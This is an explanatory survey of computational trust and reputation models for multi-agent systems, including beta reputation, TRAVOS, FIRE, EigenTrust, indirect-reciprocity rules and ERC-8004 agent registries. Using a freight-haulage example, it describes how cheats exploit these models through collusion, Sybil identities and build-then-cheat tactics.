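# Computational moral reasoning in multi-agent systems: reputation, trust and coalition formation among autonomous agents

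## Agents, social dilemmas and the meaning of trust, reputation and coalition

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system is a set of such programs that share an environment, where each one's actions affect what the others can achieve. Computational moral reasoning in these systems is the study of how to build agents that judge their own and other agents' conduct and act on those judgements. It draws on older research into trust, reputation and coalitions, because an agent that meets unfamiliar agents must first decide which ones to deal with.

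Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, argue that open systems make it hard to deal with unfamiliar agents. Their agents work for different owners with different aims, and can join and leave freely. A seller can take payment for poor goods, leave, and return under a new name with a clean record.

In an invented freight example, a haulage agent, A, can work with three others, B, C and D. B delivered on time in 8 of 10 jobs and C in 2 of 2, while D is unknown. B also hid hazardous cargo on 7 of its 10 jobs. A must decide which agents to rely on, join or refuse.

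### How designers build agents

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design represents an agent's reasons as explicit statements. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes beliefs as the agent's information about the world, desires as its goals, and intentions as the desires it has committed to pursuing. Michael Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* splits the reasoning into deliberation, which chooses a state of affairs to aim for and produces an intention, and means-ends reasoning, which works out how to get there and produces a plan. For A, a belief might be "B was late twice in ten jobs", a desire "the load is at the port by Friday", and an intention "get this load there with C". The plan would then be to ask C for a price, book a slot and track the truck. After each step, A checks what happened, revises its beliefs and repeats the process.

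Rao and Georgeff (1995) described an air-traffic management system built along these lines, OASIS, which was then being tested at Sydney airport. A year later, Rao (1996) conceded that a large gap remained between theory and practice. Proving things in the logics of belief and intention took too much computation, so working systems mostly stored the three attitudes as plain data structures. Programmers also tend to write the plans in advance, which lets the agent choose quickly but leaves it stuck in situations nobody foresaw.

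In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a numerical reward, such as +1 for a load that arrives on time and −1 for a late one. The agent tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward over the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. The policy need not contain an explicit goal of punctuality, and hidden cargo makes no difference to it unless the reward accounts for it. The two designs can be combined. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists work on BDI agents that learn the conditions under which a plan applies.

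A language-model agent chooses its actions using a large language model, a network trained on text. The model reads a description of the situation and writes the next action. Designers can state the agent's goals in plain words in the prompt, and the agent can write out reasons. Dignum and Dignum object that its intentions are still implicit, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour, and that good past results do not guarantee a good next one. In their example, an agent books a conference traveller a flight home after the last session, but on another trip picks one on the final morning because the fare is on sale. Their objection concerns guarantees more than skill. It is fair for anybody who has to certify a system, although the BDI agent achieves its predictability by doing nothing outside its plans.

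### Three games and an equilibrium

Agents with different owners can face a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges.

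Staying silent counts as cooperating here, and confessing counts as defecting. Any game has this structure if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, where T goes to a lone defector, R to each of two cooperators, P to each of two defectors and S to a lone cooperator. The table gives example payoffs for this game and for the donation game.

| Own move | Other's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) |
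|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R = 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | T = 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 0 | −1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can do better by changing its own move alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

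The donation game reduces the dilemma to an act of help, in which a donor gives up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. When two agents each choose whether to give, Hauert and McAvoy (2024) note in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that refusing saves exactly c regardless of what the partner does. Mutual giving leaves each agent better off by only b − c. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) extends this to the limit c = b, where mutual giving yields the same as mutual refusal and no strategy, however long its memory, can make giving the best reply.

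With more players, the dilemma can persist even when each recipient gets only a small benefit. *Coopshift* (2026) tests language models on such games. Each of three players starts with 2 points, and each cooperator gives up c points to give b points to each of the other two. In one setting, where c is 0.6 and b is 0.72, three cooperators finish with 2.84 points each and three defectors with 2, but a lone defector finishes with 3.44.

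In the public goods game the help goes into a common pool. Each of n players may contribute c, the rules multiply the total by a factor r, and everybody gets an equal share whether or not they paid in. With k contributors a defector receives

$$\pi_D(k) = \frac{k r c}{n}$$

and a contributor receives that amount less c. Let four hauliers each decide whether to put 10 into a shared depot, with r = 2. If all pay, the pool of 40 becomes 80, and each haulier nets 10. If one holds back, the pool of 30 becomes 60; the one who held back gets 15 and the others net 5. If nobody pays, nobody gets anything, and that is again the only equilibrium, because each 10 paid in returns only 5 to the payer. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, state the condition as 1 < r < n. Above 1 the group profits from contributions, and below n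 the contributor loses on its own.

Hauert and McAvoy doubt that real public goods often behave so neatly, and they let the multiplier depend on the number of contributors. Suppose the depot's multiplier rises in equal steps from 1 with a single contributor to 3 with four. If all four hauliers pay, each nets 20, and one who dropped out would get 17.5. If nobody pays, the first to contribute would lose 7.5. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, since no haulier gains by changing its choice alone. A haulier does best to pay only if it expects all three others to pay.

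That difference matters for trust because an agent's best move in the depot with the rising multiplier depends on what its partner will do, whereas in a single round of the linear games it does not. Expecting to meet a partner again can also give an agent a reason to care how that partner behaves. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in succession, and the players did not defect throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash replied that this was not evidence about one-shot play. Nash also noted that in a game with no fixed end, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, and that two such players are in equilibrium.

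### Trust, image and reputation

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as an agent's belief that another party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, when it has a chance to gain by defecting. Late delivery is one of their examples of defection. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone wanted to know what such a belief consists of. In the reading of Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, agent i trusts agent j to do an action in order to achieve a goal if and only if:

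1. i has the goal;
2. i believes that j is capable of the action;
3. i believes that j has the power to achieve the goal by doing it;
4. i believes that j intends to do it.

The logic defines these conditions exactly. Capability means that j can carry out the action. Power means that the goal holds after every possible way of carrying it out. This is strict, and Herzig and colleagues mention a looser version in which the action only has to make the goal more likely. Intention means that j prefers to act here and now. A's goal is to have the load at the port by Friday, so trusting B means believing that B has a working truck, that B's run would get the load there in time, and that B intends to make the run. Herzig and colleagues call this occurrent trust. A may also have dispositional trust, a standing belief that B would deliver whenever certain conditions held, such as payment in advance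 and open roads.

Other researchers treat trust simply as a probability. Ramchurn and colleagues object that the four-part account draws too heavily on human psychology and lacks a rational footing, and they suggest basing the beliefs on records of past dealings. That seems the right way to combine the two approaches, but a record of results doesn't show why an agent failed. B was late twice, and a breakdown, a closed road or a better-paid load elsewhere would each produce the same "8 of 10", though A would want to react differently to each. Formulas for reliability start from this count, which mixes together causes that the four conditions separate.

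An agent can also believe something about another agent without relying on it. For A's decisions, trust means an agent's readiness to rely on another agent for a particular thing, so A might trust B with a pallet but not with a tanker. This fits how Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) describe trust in *Principles of trust for MAS*, as a bet that carries risk.

Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci distinguished two things that everyday speech calls "reputation", and Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006) implemented the distinction in a working program, *Repage*. Image is one agent's own evaluation of another, based on what it has seen or been told. Reputation is the evaluation that circulates in a group. An agent that accepts that a haulier has a bad reputation believes that people call it bad, but need not think that it is bad. In intermediate cases, a listener could still name everyone who holds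 the opinion or has heard the talk. The evaluation becomes reputation in the full sense when it is attributed only to an unspecified "they".

An agent can therefore pass on a reputation without vouching for it, so an evaluation can spread through a population in which most members do not believe it. Suppose seven of ten dispatchers privately think well of a haulier, but all ten have heard that it is careless. Its reputation in Conte and Paolucci's sense is bad, but Ramchurn and colleagues would score it well because they take reputation to be mainly an aggregate of members' opinions. Herzig and colleagues agree with Conte and Paolucci on this point. They define reputation as a group belief, which the members publicly accept but do not necessarily each believe.

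A coalition is a group of agents that act together and share what they gain. A coalition structure divides all the agents into separate coalitions. The four hauliers can form 15 structures, from everyone alone to everyone together, and A can belong to eight different coalitions, including the one that contains only A. Solution concepts identify which structures would be stable. Joining B goes further than hiring B for one load, because A then takes a share of what B earns, however B earned it.

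### Reliable and right

Whether a partner will keep its promise is a separate question from whether its actions are right. The language of game theory makes the two easy to confuse because "cooperate" sounds like praise. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperators are two bank robbers who protect each other by staying silent. The payoff table covers only the players, so it leaves out harm to the bank, or to a dock worker who opens B's trailer without protective gear.

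B often delivers on time while hiding hazardous cargo. Eight of its ten trips were on time and seven carried hidden hazardous cargo, so at least five of the on-time trips carried it and at most three did not. An agent that logs only delivery times will count those five as successes. Concealment may even help B keep to its schedule, since declared hazardous loads can face extra checks and restricted routes.

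Some theories of trust do include norms. Herzig and colleagues report a refinement by Robert Demolombe and Emiliano Lorini that distinguishes two reasons an agent might have for acting. A willing agent acts when it believes its partner wants it to, and an obedient agent acts when it believes it is obliged to. A willing B would hide cargo for any customer who asked, while an obedient B would declare it if it took the transport rules to be binding. Even so, trust in B's obedience is only a prediction about B, and A still needs its own moral rules and ethical principles to judge whether the rules B follows are good.

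Sabater and colleagues define image as a rating of an agent as good or bad "with respect to a norm, a standard, or a skill". One label can thus cover both driving well and behaving well, so A does better to keep separate images of B for punctuality and conduct. On punctuality, B is a usable partner with a longer record than C's, but the image of B's conduct gives A grounds to refuse B a load that B would probably deliver on time.

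## Estimating a partner's reliability from experience and reports

### An agent's own records

Suppose agent A has worked with agent B ten times and with agent C twice. B delivered 80% of its jobs on time and C delivered 100%, but C's figure means little after only two jobs. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a formula that allows for short records.

Treat each job as good or bad, and suppose that a partner does a good job with some fixed probability p, which A does not know. Before the first job, A counts every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For any given p, a particular sequence of r good jobs and s bad ones has probability p^r(1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule then weights each value of p by how probable it makes the record, which gives the curve

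$$f(p) \propto p^{r}(1-p)^{s}$$

This is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. A's estimate is the average value of p under the curve:

$$E[p] = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{r+1}(1-p)^s\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{r}(1-p)^s\,dp} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

In effect, A adds two imaginary jobs to the record, one good and one bad. They strongly affect the estimate at first, but their effect becomes negligible as the record grows. If m is the estimate, the standard deviation of the curve is √(m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3)), which shrinks as jobs accumulate.

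| Haulier | On time | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance that the true rate is below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 3% |
| C | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 12.5% |
| D | no jobs | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |

B and C are equally good choices for a single load, since the estimated chance of an on-time delivery is 0.75 with either. The spread matters when A plans further ahead, because a contract for fifty loads is riskier with C. But A learns more from a trial load with C than with B, since one more job moves C's estimate to 0.80 or 0.60, and B's only to 0.77 or 0.69. The formula also handles mixed results. A load that arrives on time but dented can add half a point to each count.

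All this assumes that p never changes. But a haulier may lose its best drivers or come under new management, which makes its old jobs a poor guide to its future ones. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new job. The order of B's jobs then affects its score. With λ = 0.9, B scores 0.79 if its two late jobs were its first two, and 0.66 if they were its last two.

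If a haulier does 25 good jobs and then a run of bad ones, its estimated reliability falls below one half at the seventh bad job when λ = 0.9. Without forgetting, the estimate reaches one half only at the twenty-fifth. Forgetting also makes the estimate less certain, because at λ = 0.9 the two counts can never add up to more than 10. Even a haulier with a perfect record cannot score above 11/12, or 0.92, and B's ten jobs count as only 6.5. Forgetting helps cheats too, because bad deeds fade as fast as good ones. A haulier that has been late on every job for years needs only seven good jobs in a row to climb back above one half.

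### Reports from witnesses

A has no record for D, but a witness, W, reports that D delivered on time in 20 of 20 jobs. If A counts these jobs in full, D scores 21/22, or 0.95. If A gives the report a quarter of that weight, the 20 jobs count as 5 and D scores 6/7, or 0.86. D scores higher than B and C either way, so A needs a reason for choosing a particular weight.

Jøsang and Ismail derive one from the witness's own reputation. If W has R good marks and S bad ones, its report of r good jobs and s bad ones counts as

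$$r' = \frac{2Rr}{(S+2)(r+s+2)+2R}$$

good jobs, and the same expression with s in place of r on top gives the bad ones. With seven good marks and no bad ones, W's 20 jobs count as 4.8, which is close to a quarter. The weakness is that W may have earned its marks by driving well, and a punctual haulier can still lie about a friend or a rival.

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, judge a witness by what happened after its earlier reports. An agent that uses their model starts from its own record and works out the probability that a partner's true rate lies within some margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, that probability is 0.58 for B, 0.34 for C and 0.20 for D. If A has set its threshold at 0.5, it goes by its own record on B and consults witnesses about C and D. It then handles W's report on D as follows:

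1. It turns "20 of 20" into an expected rate, 0.95, and finds the band that contains it. Five bands of equal width divide the scale, and 0.95 lies in the top one, from 0.8 to 1.
2. It looks up the earlier occasions when W gave a report in that band and A went on to deal with the agent concerned, and counts the good and bad outcomes.
3. It builds a beta distribution from those counts. The share of the distribution that lies inside the band is W's accuracy, ρ.
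4. It pulls W's estimate E towards 0.5, the value for complete ignorance, so that the adjusted estimate is 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5). It adjusts the standard deviation in the same way, towards 0.29.

If A has never tested W, the distribution is flat, ρ is 0.2 and D scores 0.59, behind B and C. Six earlier reports in the top band, each followed by a good job, raise ρ to 0.79 and D's score to 0.86, the same as the quarter weight gave. If only three of the six had turned out well, ρ would be 0.03 and D would score 0.52. At ρ = 0.25, D would score 0.61 rather than 0.86, so accuracy does not simply multiply the number of jobs.

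Step 4 adjusts the standard deviation because a liar could otherwise gain influence by claiming to have seen many outcomes. Teacy and colleagues describe an agent with an estimate of 0.66 from about 800 outcomes. A report of about 400 outcomes, half of them good, lowers the estimate to 0.61. A report of about 10,000, also half good, lowers it to 0.51, nearly cancelling the effect of the agent's earlier evidence.

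The test of TRAVOS used 20 witnesses and 101 simulated providers, whose true reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Honest witnesses passed on their records, noisy ones added random error, and liars reported the reverse of what they had seen. The comparison model was a version of the beta system that discards reports far from the average. In populations with liars, TRAVOS had an average error no larger than the beta system's, and its error fell as the consumer gained experience of the witnesses. The beta system did not learn from that experience. When all 20 witnesses lied, though, both models did worse than a consumer that rated every provider 0.5. When all 20 were noisy, the beta system was slightly more accurate until the consumer had dealt with each witness about ten times. Discarding outliers works only while most witnesses are honest. TRAVOS doesn't need an honest majority,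 but it does assume that providers behave the same way over time.

### Several kinds of evidence, or one score for everybody

An agent that lacks experience of a partner can draw on more than witness reports. In ReGreT, a model by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra, an agent combines an individual dimension (its own dealings), a social dimension (what others report and how they are related) and an ontological dimension, which combines judgements of delivery, price and quality into a general one such as "good haulier". Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, add that when there is no other information, ReGreT can fall back on prejudice, by which they mean an estimate based on the group the partner belongs to.

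FIRE builds on ReGreT. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, set out its four components: an agent's own experience, witness reports, rules about roles, and references that the candidate itself supplies. Ratings run from −1 to +1. Within each component the agent takes a weighted average, and for every component except the role rules a rating that is t days old has weight e^(−t/h), where the builder chooses h. With h = 30, a month-old rating counts 37% as much as today's. The overall score averages the components again:

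$$T = \frac{\sum_K w_K\,\rho_K\,T_K}{\sum_K w_K\,\rho_K}$$

Here T_K is the score from component K, w_K is the importance that the user gives it, and ρ_K is its reliability, which depends on how many ratings there are and how closely they agree. Suppose A gives its own experience an importance of 4, witnesses 2, and roles and references 1 each. A has no experience with D, so that component has reliability 0 and does not affect the result. Witness reports score 0.9 with reliability 0.5, the rule that members of the port's haulage association are fairly punctual scores 0.4 with reliability 0.8, and D's own references score 1.0 with reliability 0.2. The result is 0.71. References help when no witness is available, but D will show A its best ones. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir class FIRE among the models that do not account for lying, and ReGreT among those that do.

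With all these models A and C can hold different opinions of D. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted one score per member that holds for the whole network. Their setting was file sharing, where some members uploaded fake files. Each member i subtracts its bad dealings with j from its good ones, replaces negative results with 0, and divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out sums to 1. Call these shares c_ij and put them in a matrix C. The scores t then come from repeating

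$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T} t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

until they stop changing. Each member passes its current score on to those it trusts, in proportion to its shares, so praise from a highly rated member is worth more. The vector p divides a fixed portion, a, among members that the operator trusts from the start.

Let A, B and C haul for each other. A has 8 good jobs and 2 bad with B, a balance of 6, and a balance of 2 with C, so it gives B a share of 0.75 and C a share of 0.25. B trusts A and C equally, and C has worked only with A. With a = 0.2, and A as the one member trusted from the start, the scores settle quickly:

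| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Limit | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

These values are shares of a fixed total, not chances of a good delivery. C ranks below B although it has never been late for A, partly because A has used it less. A newcomer with an excellent but short record will be at the same disadvantage.

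### What a single number hides

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a single number because it obscures differences in competence, willingness and opportunity. A penalty clause may persuade a haulier to stop putting better-paid loads first, but it won't help if the haulier has no driver for night runs. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir note that in cognitive models of this kind, the beliefs formed in reaching the final figure can matter as much as the figure itself.

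One approach is to keep several scores and explain how they combine. Nunes and colleagues score providers separately on quality, timeliness and cost, and generate a sentence identifying which of these decided the comparison. In their example, one provider beats another by 0.64 to 0.58 overall, although the loser is much more punctual (0.91 against 0.59), which would matter to a buyer in a hurry. In a study with 30 people, participants who saw only the explanations did as well at judging the providers as those who saw the full table of scores, though they said they preferred the table.

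This answers only part of the objection, because quality and timeliness are kinds of result, and Castelfranchi and Falcone were asking about causes. A could track causes better by logging a reason for every late job and keeping a separate beta count for each reason. But B has a motive to blame every delay on a closed road, and A can rarely check. For an ordinary load on ordinary terms, the single number seems good enough, since A has to rank the candidates somehow. It becomes a poor guide once A can change the terms or the next job differs from the ones on record.

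### False praise, new names and one large theft

A dishonest agent can raise its reputation score without improving its service. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Mutual praise also inflates scores in EigenTrust. In the three-haulier example, suppose C stops vouching for A and vouches only for D, and D vouches only for C. Nobody else has ever worked with D. If a is 0, C and D end up with all the trust, because it flows into the pair and never out. With a = 0.2, D still gets 0.26, as much as A and more than B, which gets 0.16. The members trusted from the start limit the damage, but honest hauliers that still trust C keep passing trust to the pair.

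An agent that can easily get new names can collude without partners by posing as many participants at once. John Douceur called this trick a "Sybil attack" and argued in 2002 that a network cannot reliably prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities. Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, points out that an agent with a low reputation also has an incentive to start again under a new name. Under the beta formula, doing so raises the score of any agent below 0.5, because a stranger scores exactly 0.5.

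A can respond by giving strangers a lower starting score. If A adds one good and four bad imaginary jobs, a stranger starts at 0.2 and needs three good jobs to reach one half. This penalises honest newcomers such as D for the behaviour of cheats. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable where agents can freely change names, and that it disadvantages every honest newcomer.

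An agent can also build a good score on small deals and then cheat on a large one. Suppose D delivers twenty loads worth 100 euros each. It scores 0.95, so A gives it a load worth 50,000 euros, which D steals. Even after the theft, D scores 21/23, or 0.91. Jøsang and Ismail allow each deal to be weighted by its value. If every 1,000 euros counts as one job, D scores 0.75 before the theft and 0.06 after it. The score of 0.75 is the useful one, because it reflects how little D has carried and is available to A before the large deal.

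### A market full of deliberate cheats

Designers of these models usually tested them against sellers that cheated at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested them against sellers that planned their cheating. They built their own simulated market because the field's shared testbed, ART, allowed only one price. Their market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest ones, 250 that cheated half the time at random, and 250 that followed the attack under test. An honest sale earned the seller 25% of the price as profit, while a seller that cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price. Buyers learned after 14 days whether they had been cheated. They always reported the outcome honestly and received every other buyer's reports, which favoured the trust models. Each simulation ran for 1,000 days, and the results come from the second half.

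The comparison also included three models besides the beta system and TRAVOS. Buyers in Tran and Cohen's model learn only from their own purchases. Yu and Singh's model uses a theory of evidence that distinguishes lack of belief from disbelief, and its buyers pass questions along a chain of neighbours. In Basic Trunits, the market operator requires each seller to put up trust units in proportion to the value of a sale, and a seller that cheats loses them.

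The table gives the average profit of a cheat as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100, cheating pays better than honesty.

| Seller's behaviour | Tran–Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu–Singh | Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Offers the same goods under many names, delivers honestly | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, takes a new name | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
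| Always cheats and keeps changing names | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| All of these except the many-names tactic, run at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Four of the five systems worked against sellers who cheated at random, but all five failed against several of the planned attacks. The sellers did not need to know which system they faced, because they opened an account for each tactic and stopped using the ones that failed. Kerr and Cohen chose the attacks' settings, such as the 45 days, without tuning them.

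TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta system against every planned attack. Its buyers discount a witness's reports until the witness has proved reliable, but all the witnesses here were honest, so the buyers only lost useful information. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough experience of a seller, it also stops using other buyers' reports, so it misses their warnings when the seller starts cheating. That seems a fair criticism of the design, but the market had none of the lying witnesses that TRAVOS is meant to handle. Trunits resisted cheating on large sales because each sale changes a seller's balance in proportion to the sale's value. It failed against sellers who rejoined under new names because every new seller started with some free units.

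The study has limits. A third of all sellers used the attack under test, each percentage comes from one example run (though Kerr and Cohen found the results very consistent between runs), and they did not test FIRE, ReGreT or EigenTrust. They also note that a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that a system is secure. The results still show that a system's success against sellers who cheat at random is weak evidence that it would be safe in an open market, and that most of the damage came from letting sellers create new names freely.

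### Registries for AI agents in 2026

Software agents can now look each other up in public registries. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries for agents from different organisations, kept on a blockchain so that no single firm controls the records. An identity registry gives each agent a permanent entry, a reputation registry stores ratings from its clients, and a validation registry stores independent checks of its work. The contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) went live on Ethereum in January 2026, but ERC-8004 was still a proposed standard as of October 2026.

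*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The number of ratings had grown quickly, since *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains only 980, from 197 clients, and by mid-May there were about 155,000 across the three chains. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three.

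| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
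| Median fee for posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders, and most of the ratings are useless to a prospective client, partly because raters use the number field for whatever they like. Some enter marks out of 5 or 100, while others enter a yes or no, or revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary simply averages them all, so one extreme entry can move a score to any value. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, down to zero. Capping entries at 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that one more perfect rating would lift the typical agent's score above 90.

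The Sybil figures need some care because Xiong and colleagues flag reviewers whose accounts trace back to the same original funder, and unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. But they also found groups of linked accounts that worked through long lists of agents, posting the same scores with the same labels, which supports the Sybil interpretation. The flagged ratings raised the typical affected score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so they do not all look like false praise. Much of the activity may be bulk automated posting, and nobody has yet shown that it cost a client money.

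The designers anticipated some of this. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that unfiltered summaries are open to Sybil attacks and expects others to build services that rate the reviewers. That draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues examined impose neither rule. They only stop an agent's owner or operator from rating it, and the owner can avoid that restriction by using a second account.

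The beta formula would improve on the plain average, since one perfect rating would give an agent 0.67 instead of the maximum score. But a cheat could still bring an unknown agent to 0.99 with 98 false ratings, which cost about 26 cents in fees on Base. Most of the repairs that Xiong and colleagues recommend therefore concern who may rate and at what price. They would tie each rating to a payment or a completed task, cap the influence of each funder instead of each account, and make reviewers put up a stake that they lose if a rating is successfully disputed. They would also fix a unit and a range for every label, and replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean. Separate projects already do some of this. For example, a service called Helixa computes its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average.

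*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits what a cheat can gain from fake names. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a cluster of names can draw only on what honest agents outside it have extended to its members. If honest hauliers have extended 500 euros of credit to D and its friends, D can invent a thousand more friends and the group can still take at most 500 euros. This limit doesn't show whether D deserved the credit, so each honest agent still has to estimate that from its own records and from witnesses it has tested.

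## Deciding which acts should earn a good reputation

A reputation system needs an assessment rule, which determines whether an observed act makes the actor's reputation good or bad. Estimates of reliability start from a count of good and bad jobs, which are easy to tell apart when the jobs are deliveries. Acts of help are harder to classify. Suppose that B's truck breaks down and B asks C to take over the load, but C knows that B hides hazardous cargo and refuses. If A lowers C's reputation for this, hauliers learn that it is safer to help B than to turn it away. But if A excuses C, any haulier can excuse its own refusal to help by calling the other party a cheat.

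Most research on rules for assigning reputations concerns indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others instead of those who have helped oneself. This research uses the donation game, in which a donor who helps loses c and the recipient gains b.

### Image scoring and the price of punishment

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player an image score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Everybody sees the same score, so it works as a reputation rather than a private image. Each player has a threshold and helps recipients whose score is at least that high. In one simulation, 100 players with random thresholds met in 125 random pairs per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs.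 After 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0, so each helped anybody whose score was not negative.

This outcome did not last once Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations. Without defectors, players who helped everyone did as well as those who discriminated, and sometimes spread by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, discriminating players drove the defectors out, and the cycle repeated. Cooperation also suffered when only about ten onlookers saw each act. Cooperative strategies averaged 90% of a population of 20 but only 18% of a population of 100. In a simplified version of the model, discriminating players can hold out against defectors only if q > c/b, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. With b = 3 and c = 1, a donor must know the scores of more than a third of the agents it meets.

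Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a low scorer loses a point, a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation when players sometimes fail to give help they meant to give.

If an agent's reputation depends only on its last act, occasional failures steadily reduce the share of agents with a good reputation. When every agent helps only good recipients and one intended act of help in 100 fails because of a breakdown, a donor ends up good only if it meets a good recipient and the help gets through. If a share g of the agents are good, the share after everybody has acted once is 0.99g. After 100 rounds it has fallen to 37% of its starting value, and it keeps falling. A haulier that fails to help because of a breakdown gets a bad reputation,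 and so does any agent that then refuses to help that haulier, and any agent that refuses to help that second agent.

### Four rules and the leading eight

An assessment rule can prevent this by considering the recipient's reputation. Image scoring is a first-order rule, which considers only the act. A second-order rule also considers the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own. The table gives the donor's new reputation under image scoring and three second-order rules.

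| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

If everybody regards B as bad and C refuses to help B, C loses its good name under image scoring and shunning, but keeps it under simple standing and stern judging. Under shunning, C would lose its good name even by helping, so being asked by B is enough to ruin it. Shunning therefore fails the breakdown test in the same way as image scoring. Under simple standing and stern judging, agents get a bad name only when their attempts to help fail, and about 99% of agents have a good name at any time.

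In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the third-order rules. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, count 2¹², or 4,096, such strategies. Each has an assessment rule with eight entries, one for each combination of a good or bad donor, a good or bad recipient, and help or refusal. It also has an action rule with four entries, which tells the donor when to help. Eight of the strategies, the "leading eight", sustain cooperation and keep defectors out when everybody agrees on who is good and who is bad.

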